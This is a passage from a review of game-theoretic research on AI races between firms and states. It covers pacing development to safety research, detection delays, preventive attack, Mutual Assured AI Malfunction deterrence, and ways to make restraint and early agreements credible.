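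In this model, however, accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, so restraint cannot gain time. The cost is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do. As in the earlier game under that assumption, even a huge cost therefore gives a country no reason to hold back if its rival is racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation, in a model where those risks accumulate.

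### Pacing at the speed of safety research

Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier prompted a model in which rivals can adjust their speed at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may increase as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm with capability *X* whose rival has capability *Y* earns exp(*αX* − *βY*), so its own progress raises its profits at the rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers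 them at a smaller rate *β*.

Suppose both firms are at the safety threshold. If both pace, moving at speed *g*, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, which is faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but they risk disaster at every moment. When the disaster rate is lower than this extra growth, racing is worth more to both firms and pacing cannot last indefinitely.

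A higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. If the leader slows from full speed to *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, since the rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not it slows. In return, the leader stays at the safety threshold and avoids the danger until the rival catches up. When the disaster rate exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader does better by slowing down for that period, even against a rival that never slows, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs separate three cases, for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.

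| Disaster rate | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the risk grows with distance from the threshold, the rate to use is the constant rate that would reduce the value of permanent racing by the same amount. In the paper's worked example, this rate is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Relative to a firm's current rate of profit, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 and permanent racing 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. But if one firm has a lead of 0.1 and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. This is slightly less than it would get by racing at once, so neither firm can bring about the better outcome alone.

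These risks are very high. At a constant rate of 0.9, the probability of a disaster within one unit of time is 59%. In that time, a racing firm with an idle rival would multiply its profits by more than seven. The units are arbitrary, but whatever the unit, firms that care only about profit will pace only if the danger is of the same order as the growth they would give up. If a forecast of a large jump doubles the expected gains from capability, *α* and *β*, both cutoffs double. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses in a disaster, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace at lower risks.

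Faster safety research makes pacing easier. At *g* = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace can move almost at full speed and give up little growth. Stafford and colleagues found that a modest safety breakthrough could make a race more dangerous by tempting states to deploy. Here, continuing safety research sets how fast firms can advance without danger, so speeding it up gives them more reason to pace.

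The pacing strategy also covers firms that are not level. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader slows down or pauses if waiting is worth more to it than keeping its lead. If both firms are equally far above the safety threshold, they pause until the threshold reaches them, unless that would take too long. With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, they race if it would take more than about 0.12 units of time. The same two firms might therefore pace if they started early but race if they started late, even with the same payoffs.

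Firms can also sustain safe pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. If the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms value pacing at least as much as mutual racing. There is no known last round from which the agreement could unravel. But sufficiently patient firms may instead cooperate by taking turns at risky development above the safety threshold. At some intermediate levels of risk, this is also an equilibrium and leaves both firms better off than safe pacing would.

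The model's main limitation is that each improvement earns more money but no lead ever becomes decisive. That fits companies selling successive AI systems better than it fits states that expect the winner to dominate the loser. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a decisive prize near the end would add a temptation to race that the model leaves out.

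### How long progress can stay hidden

To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models earn money, create danger or become visible to the other firm. A cheater can therefore race for a time *L* before the rival finds out. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too.

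Pacing survives unless the delay *L* before a rival notices cheating is long enough to make cheating worth more than pacing. In the example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4. A cheater's profits grow at the rate 1.5 while its rival still paces, and at the rate 1 once both race. With a constant disaster rate *λ*, cheating is worth (1 − *E*)/(1.5 + *λ*) + *E*/(2 + *λ*), where *E* = exp(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*). The longest delay at which pacing survives is zero at *λ* = 0.5, 0.27 units of time at *λ* = 0.75 and 0.61 at *λ* = 0.9. From *λ* = 1 upwards there is no limit, because pacing is worth at least as much as cheating even if nobody ever notices.

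More danger thus makes up for slower detection, but only within limits. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, firms will not pace even if they can see each other's work almost at once. The result also depends on the assumption that unreleased models are harmless. If they were dangerous, a cheater would face the risk before it earned anything, which would make cheating less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside a company could shorten or remove the delay. This can deter cheating only if rivals learn the result in time to respond. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment limited what rivals could learn from it.

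### What a state has to believe before it holds back

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states should want a mutual halt if they expect the winner of a race to superintelligence to dominate. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. But a system able to defeat a great power would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would also have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if its owners did control it, they would have the same advantage over their own parliament and courts as over foreign armies, so a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy. A rival that saw all this coming might also attack before the system was ready.

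On this view, each state prefers mutual restraint to winning, and the race is a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit the game they describe.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better when *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

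Another example in the same paper implies a much stricter requirement. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it regards as equally disastrous. It therefore builds, and given the 10% risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

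The two thresholds are so far apart because the payoff table makes winning alone hardly better than mutual racing, while in the other example the winner has only a 10% chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the dangers of war and concentrated power add to that 10%. But how good verification has to be depends on whether governments see winning alone as nearly as bad as losing. Most supporters of racing do not, so the 11% threshold is unlikely to persuade them.

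Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a disaster must be before a state pauses. They use four variables:

- the capability gap between a frontrunner and a laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which both states bear;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*.

If no disaster occurs, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − *W*. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but slows the state down. A state that pauses can still win in the model, so pausing is closer to slowing down than to stopping completely.

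Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, either outcome is stable, depending on what each state expects of the other. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears disaster and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

Their formulas show how these worlds depend on the gap. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, two equal states both race if the cost *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is ahead by 0.2, both race when *C* is below 1.4, only the frontrunner pauses between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above that. At a cost of 2, equal rivals could agree to pause, but a laggard would race. At a cost of 5, unequal rivals would both pause, while equal rivals might still race out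 of mistrust. A clear lead may therefore make matters better or worse, as in Stafford and colleagues' work.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states also race less when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Doubling *σ*, which sets the amount of luck, to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. *σ* is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so the result supports the earlier finding that states take more risks when small advantages decide the race. Roussel and colleagues instead describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and conclude that certainty about reaching it favours racing. But somebody always builds superintelligence in their equations, so the model does not test what happens when governments doubt that anyone can.

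The 15% risk is also hard to defend. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, and on an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Those researchers were judging the long-run effects of AI in general, whereas the risk in the model is the danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the choice of risk figure changes the result a good deal.

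| Risk if a racer wins | *C* above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | *C* above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier but a lone pause much harder, because in the model a racer gains more speed the more safety it sacrifices. A 30% risk therefore brings twice the head start of a 15% risk. If the extra danger brought no extra speed, a higher risk would lower the thresholds for both kinds of pause.

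Roussel and colleagues believe that since 2023 governments have come to see a disaster as more harmful, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These events show that worry has spread, but not that any government considers a disaster 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

More danger does not always favour stopping, either. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers a disaster that can happen only while somebody is still advancing, so stopping removes the risk. It also considers a risk that becomes permanent once AI reaches a certain level. In that case, firms are restrained by how much further progress would add to the risk, and a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race because firms that already face a high chance of ruin have less of a future to protect.

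### What rivals should know about each other

Pacing works better when firms can quickly see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will see this and speed up too, so seeing a rival's conduct deters cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, however, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other's choices. Knowing everyone's capability usually makes disaster more likely there, because learning a rival's position can encourage a team to gamble.

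The same evidence often reveals both that a rival has broken an agreement and that the laggard is losing, as it may when the laggard learns that the rival's internal model is far ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the race is left. If years remain and no lead is decisive, the laggard can respond to a breach by speeding up and still hope to catch up. If the rival is months from a decisive advantage, retaliation comes too late, and a reckless gamble may be the laggard's only chance. Openness is therefore most useful when it starts early, which agrees with Tan's argument that monitoring can become dangerous near the end of the race.

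In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms choose when to stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped after a random delay. If the news is immediate and both firms are known to be rational, neither goes past the point where a firm would stop if its rival stood still. If the news is slow enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium. A firm that stops alone falls behind and remains in danger until its rival finds out and stops too. But faster news can also do harm when rivals distrust each other.

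Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be irrational and never stop. In their example, each firm thinks there is only about a one in twelve chance that the other is rational. Even so, if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival, rational firms can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, rational firms can once more both stop. In the middle range, a firm loses little by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. With slower news, waiting for proof is too dangerous. With very fast news, a firm does better by stopping first, because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

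This example is very simplified, and its firms risk stopping when they trust each other so little only because racing would almost certainly destroy them. But it suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could break an agreement that worked without it, while a large improvement would strengthen the agreement.

Ideally, then, each side would learn quickly whether the other was keeping its promise, but not how far ahead the other was. A pause comes closer to this ideal than pacing does, because rivals can also use the measurements of progress that pacing requires to work out who is winning. Katzke and Futerman draw on a related idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that prove compliance also tend to reveal military secrets.

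## Preventive attack when a rival is about to pull ahead

A state that learns it is losing the AI race can speed up, gamble on an unsafe system, accept defeat or attack its rival. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such attacks are puzzling because war destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both foresee the rival's rise, they could agree on terms that reflect it and avoid the war.

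Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Rational states may still fail to reach it for two main reasons. Each may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and have an incentive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength.

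### The promise that a rising state cannot keep

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large and fast a shift in power has to be for this problem to cause war. The example below applies Powell's reasoning to invented numbers.

Two states divide 1 unit of benefits a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10 today. Either state can start a war, which lowers each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner the whole stream. The rising state's chance of winning is now 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state.

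Suppose both states know that the rising state's chance of winning will be 0.9 from next year. It could then get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting and would accept nothing less, which leaves at most 2 for its rival. The most it can credibly offer today is all of this year's unit plus that remainder, discounted by a year, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The declining state can expect 4 from fighting now, so it attacks. The rising state can also expect only 4 from this war. An equal split forever would have given each state 5, and the rising state would promise that split today, but it would break the promise next year.

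If the rising state's chance of winning a war next year will be only 0.6, it could get 5 by fighting then. The best bargain is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to its rival, so the rival has no reason to attack. It has a reason only if that chance will be above about 0.77.

Let *M* be what the rising state can secure by fighting. Under Powell's general condition, war follows if next year's *M*, discounted, exceeds this year's *M* by more than the total losses from a war, which are 2 here. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in one year, the difference is 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, so war follows. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the difference is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so peace holds. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the chance rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal yearly steps, the difference would stay well below 2 each year and peace would hold.

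Neither state in this example misjudges anything, so better intelligence would not help them. Powell thinks that explanations based on uncertainty are wrong about the approach to the Second World War for this reason. In his account, Britain became steadily surer of what Hitler wanted and learned that it was unwilling to satisfy him, so uncertainty about his aims was not why it fought.

### A known date and an uncertain one

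If the jump to 0.9 is further away, the rising state can hand over the whole yearly unit for more years before it becomes strong. With two years to go, lasting peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52 to the declining state.

| Years until the jump to 0.9 | Best lasting peace, for the declining state | Fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 4 |

With three years left, lasting peace is better than an immediate attack. As the years pass, the value of peace drops below the value of fighting, which stays at 4. With two years left, the declining state still does better to wait. Its odds remain even until the jump, so it can share the benefits equally for one more year and then attack, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. A date that everyone knows exactly therefore postpones the war to the last year before the jump but does not prevent it. Restraint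 in a repeated game fails at a known last round for a similar reason.

An uncertain date can be safer because the declining state can't tell which year is the last before the jump. Suppose that each year there is a probability *h* that the jump will come the next year. If the rising state hands over everything until then, lasting peace is worth at least 4 to the declining state as long as *h* is no more than one third, which means an average wait of three years or longer, and the declining state never attacks. Above one third, it attacks at once because it might lose its last chance by waiting. A forecast that moves suddenly from distant to near, as the AI Futures Project's did in autumn 2026, could therefore lead a state that had been willing to wait to attack, leaving little time for diplomacy.

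### When the rival's programme is hidden

The discussion so far assumes that the shift in power happens without any government choosing it, as it might through faster economic growth. But a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme or an AI project, and a threat of attack might persuade it not to. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, peace prevails if rivals can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive war deters it. If rivals cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present them with the result, and because they know this, they may attack on suspicion.

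Suppose, in the same example, that the two states split the benefits equally, worth 5 to each, and one considers a programme that would raise its chance of winning to 0.9 next year. If the other sees the programme in time and attacks, the builder gets 4, less than the 5 it would have had by abstaining. If the programme stays hidden, the builder gets 0.5 this year and the equivalent of 8 from next year, worth 7.7 in all. Building is therefore the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above about 73%.

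The suspicious state also has a threshold for attacking. Peace with an innocent rival is worth 5, while peace with a secret builder is worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Since an attack is worth 4, the state attacks once it puts the chance of a secret programme above 37%, so it may attack a rival that is probably innocent. If each side lost half as much from war, the threshold would fall to 16%. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against rivals who are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

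American leaders foresaw that nuclear weapons would shift power towards the Soviet Union and later China, but they did not attack either country to prevent it. Some American officials openly favoured attacking the Soviet Union while it was still weak, but the Truman administration rejected preventive war in its 1950 strategy review, NSC-68, and the Eisenhower administration did so again in 1954. The Kennedy administration studied attacks on China's nuclear sites and in July 1963 sounded out Moscow about joint action, without success. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

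In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started up. The target was a single building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who examined Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the raid led Iraq's leaders to replace a hesitant effort with a determined, secret weapons programme. That programme was harder to detect than the reactor had been.

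### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument about preventive attack in AI policy treats it as a possible source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

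The argument starts from a state that is close to building superintelligence alone. Its rivals expect that the state can dominate them if it controls the system, and that the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. They can follow the project through espionage and have the means to disrupt it, so they start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

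The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM rivals stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that MAIM therefore needs neither a secure force for retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage.

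Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM both as a forecast of what states will do anyway and as something to strengthen. The measures they recommend include:

- telling rivals in advance which AI activities would provoke which level of sabotage;
- keeping AI projects open enough to attack that nobody has to start with missiles;
- developing inspections and other forms of verification that could later replace spying.

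In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is meant to make investment visible and limit the attacker's losses, so that nobody starts the programme. This also makes states more willing to attack an innocent rival when they can't see what it is investing in.

Root found some support for the forecast in a one-round game between the United States and China, where mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. The AI Futures Project's slowdown plan also relies on threats against data centres.

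In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts rough odds on the forecast, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the state that attacks. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China then acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The odds are one person's judgment, but they show how many separate decisions must go the right way for MAIM to work.

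### Red lines and visibility

Governments can deter an activity only if the other side knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Delaney replies that this threshold is still fuzzy. A leader could add a little computing power and a little automation at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

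Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have said they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. A state can also use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. These are fair points, but a state can obey a vague line only if it knows roughly where the line is. People use "self-improvement" both strictly and loosely, so a foreign government could honestly believe either that a rival had crossed the line or that it had not.

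David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect the process to take months to years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit.

Critics also doubt that spies could learn enough. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most AI laboratories have remarkably lax security, so capable states can spy on them. If so, foreign intelligence services may know more about unreleased models than the public does. But a laboratory that expects sabotage has a strong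 reason to improve its security, and if it succeeded, it could again hide the kind of investment that Debs and Monteiro found so dangerous when kept secret.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also argue that if a state would lose its AI project whether it obeyed the threat or was sabotaged, it loses nothing by defying the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that defiance harms the state in other ways. A racer has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions, so rivals feel justified in going further. This response makes MAIM more plausible as a way to slow a determined racer, but it also makes MAIM depend on threats beyond the loss of the project.

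### Dispersed computing

Whether sabotage would work depends heavily on where the computers are. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. A powerful state could also block the fragile supply of the best chips for months or years. The RAND essay counters that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

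In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those sites were close to Iran and outside American territory, so the attack is weak evidence of how likely strikes on a nuclear power's own territory are.

Delaney suggests that a state could probably keep developing AI eventually by moving to hardened underground sites or spreading its training runs over many places, but the move would be slow and expensive, and a rival might catch up in the meantime. Hidden malicious code could also leave the leader unable to trust its own models in military use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of ballistic missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

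MAIM differs most from the rest of the literature on hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. RAND's study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict it.

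The worked example suggests that both sides are partly right. Completed hardening makes an attack less worthwhile, which favours peace, but a rival that sees hardening coming has a reason to attack early, because its sabotage may work this year but not next. A state that buries its data centres while approaching superintelligence shortens the time its rivals have to act, and may provoke the attack it fears.

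### Whether leaders would attack

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified four things that decide whether a state attacks: the kind of power shift it expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. They examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

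Both versions find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM is mainly about the other case, in which laggards attack the leader. One plausible reason for RAND's finding is that a state that already has AGI can hope to use its new capabilities to attack without heavy losses, while a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent. The leader would also have seen what AGI can do, so it would be more certain of what it stood to lose.

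RAND expects the danger to be greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. These beliefs closely match a large, fast shift in Powell's model. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, laggards have time to catch up. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) notes that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, although not telling them seems crazy.

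In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) count war as one of three dangers of racing, along with the rival winning and humans losing control of AI. They too doubt that leaders would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing might do more, but the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

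They give three reasons why this could change. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. Leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, is also already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Powell showed that disputes over things that affect future power follow the same logic as preventive war, because conceding them makes the rival stronger later. An AI race increases Taiwan's effect on future power.

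Of these doubts, disbelief looks the least likely to last, and the shorter timelines forecast in late 2026 make it harder to rely on. While it lasts, it protects against war but also makes leaders neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

Nuclear retaliation is a stronger barrier to attack. In the worked example, war cost each side 1 out of a stream worth 10. If it cost each side more than about 1.6, the declining state would prefer peace even with the jump to 0.9 only a year away. This is partly because a later war would also be costly for the rising state, which would leave its rival more to avoid one. That protection disappears if superintelligence lets its owner disarm the other side with certainty and at no cost. The declining state could then count only on this year's unit, and would attack now unless war cost it more than 4.

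Much therefore depends on whether superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Fearon himself doubts it. Rendall and colleagues report that, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney adds that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably leave dozens of warheads working. If governments accept this, a rival's lead threatens their influence more than their survival, and war is a poor way to protect influence. But Rendall and colleagues warn that if governments are unsure, fear of a disarming strike could still make them quick to use force in a crisis.

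Open strikes on a nuclear power's data centres thus seem unlikely unless its rivals believe both that its AI is improving explosively and that their own deterrent will soon be useless. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that military cyber units already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their work. The danger is that the sabotage fails, or that its victim mistakes it for the start of a larger attack.

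### Making restraint credible

Since nobody believes the leader's promise, the leader could try to make it more believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two broad approaches. Costly signals are actions that an aggressive state would find too damaging to its own interests, or commitments that are damaging to break. Foreclosure guarantees make it difficult or impossible for the leader to attack, so its intentions matter less.

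Ordinary signals of restraint may not be credible because AI might greatly change the country sending them. A penalty that looks large today, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, may seem trivial to a country that dominates the world. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it was strong enough to ignore such penalties. Even if the present government is sincere, its successor may not be, and overwhelming power could change the views of the people who hold it. Patell and Guest conclude that if a rival is certain the United States will gain such power alone, credible restraint is difficult and may require technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy effort.

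As a technical measure, Delaney suggests writing a rule into American AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build models without the rule. Rivals would need some way to check that the rule was in place. Delaney also expects the United States to be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

A promise doesn't have to be perfect to prevent an attack, however. In the worked example, the declining state attacks because it expects to keep only 2 of the 10 units after the jump. If the rising state could bind itself to leave it 3.4 units, peace would be worth slightly more than 4 to the declining state, which would then have no reason to attack.

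Uncertainty also reduces the incentive to attack. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether AI can bring decisive superiority, whether the United States is about to gain it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. In the example, the declining state may think the jump to 0.9 might not happen. If it doesn't, the odds stay even and the state can keep as much as 6 of the 10 units. It therefore prefers peace unless it puts the chance of the jump above two thirds. A government that was 80% sure of each of Patell and Guest's three points, and treated them as independent, would be only 51% sure of all three. Modest reassurance on any one of them could keep it well below the threshold. Of the three, the United States can most directly influence what others believe about its intentions.

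## Whether to agree early, late or at a set trigger

Rivals might do best to agree while the jump in AI capability is still distant. A state that could end up either dominant or a victim has good reason to want limits on everyone, but it has little reason to accept them once it knows it will soon dominate. However, distant dangers are also vague, and governments seldom make large sacrifices to prevent something that nobody can yet describe.

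### What distance makes easier

The political scientist Oran Young thought that a "veil of uncertainty", a term from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, could help states agree on treaties. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he explains that the veil is whatever makes it hard for the parties to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. States behind it know who they are, unlike people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who do not know their own place in society. But the states do not know which rules will favour them, so they tend to accept rules they could live with in any position.

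Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to each as 100 units for certain, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

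As one state pulls ahead, the deal gets worse for the other. With the same values, a state whose chance of winning is *p* needs at least 10,000 to the power *p* to give up the gamble, so the leader demands more as its chance of winning rises.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

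The United States would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. At 99%, a deal is still possible but would leave China with at most 880 units. All this assumes that governments dislike risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes the same when it argues that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

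Economists have found a similar effect in models of environmental treaties. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) extends a 1998 result by Na and Shin about three countries that may jointly reduce pollution. Each country's benefit is the three countries' total effort multiplied by a number specific to that country, and its cost is half the square of its own effort. Treaty members choose the efforts that are best for them as a group.

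If the three numbers are 1, 2 and 3 and nobody knows which country has which, each country expects its own to be 2. Its expected payoff is then 18 whether it joins the other two or stays out, and Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins. Once everyone knows which country has which number, the country with the least to gain leaves, because it gets 0 inside the treaty and 10.5 outside. No two countries would stay together either, and the total payoff falls from 54 to 29.

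Side payments can fix this. The three countries could each get at most 10.5, 18 and 22.5 respectively by leaving a full treaty, for a total of 51. Full cooperation yields 54, which is enough to keep them all in, with 3 left over. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with such transfers, the differences between countries can even become an advantage. Losing the veil is therefore most damaging when the winners cannot compensate the losers, or cannot be trusted to.

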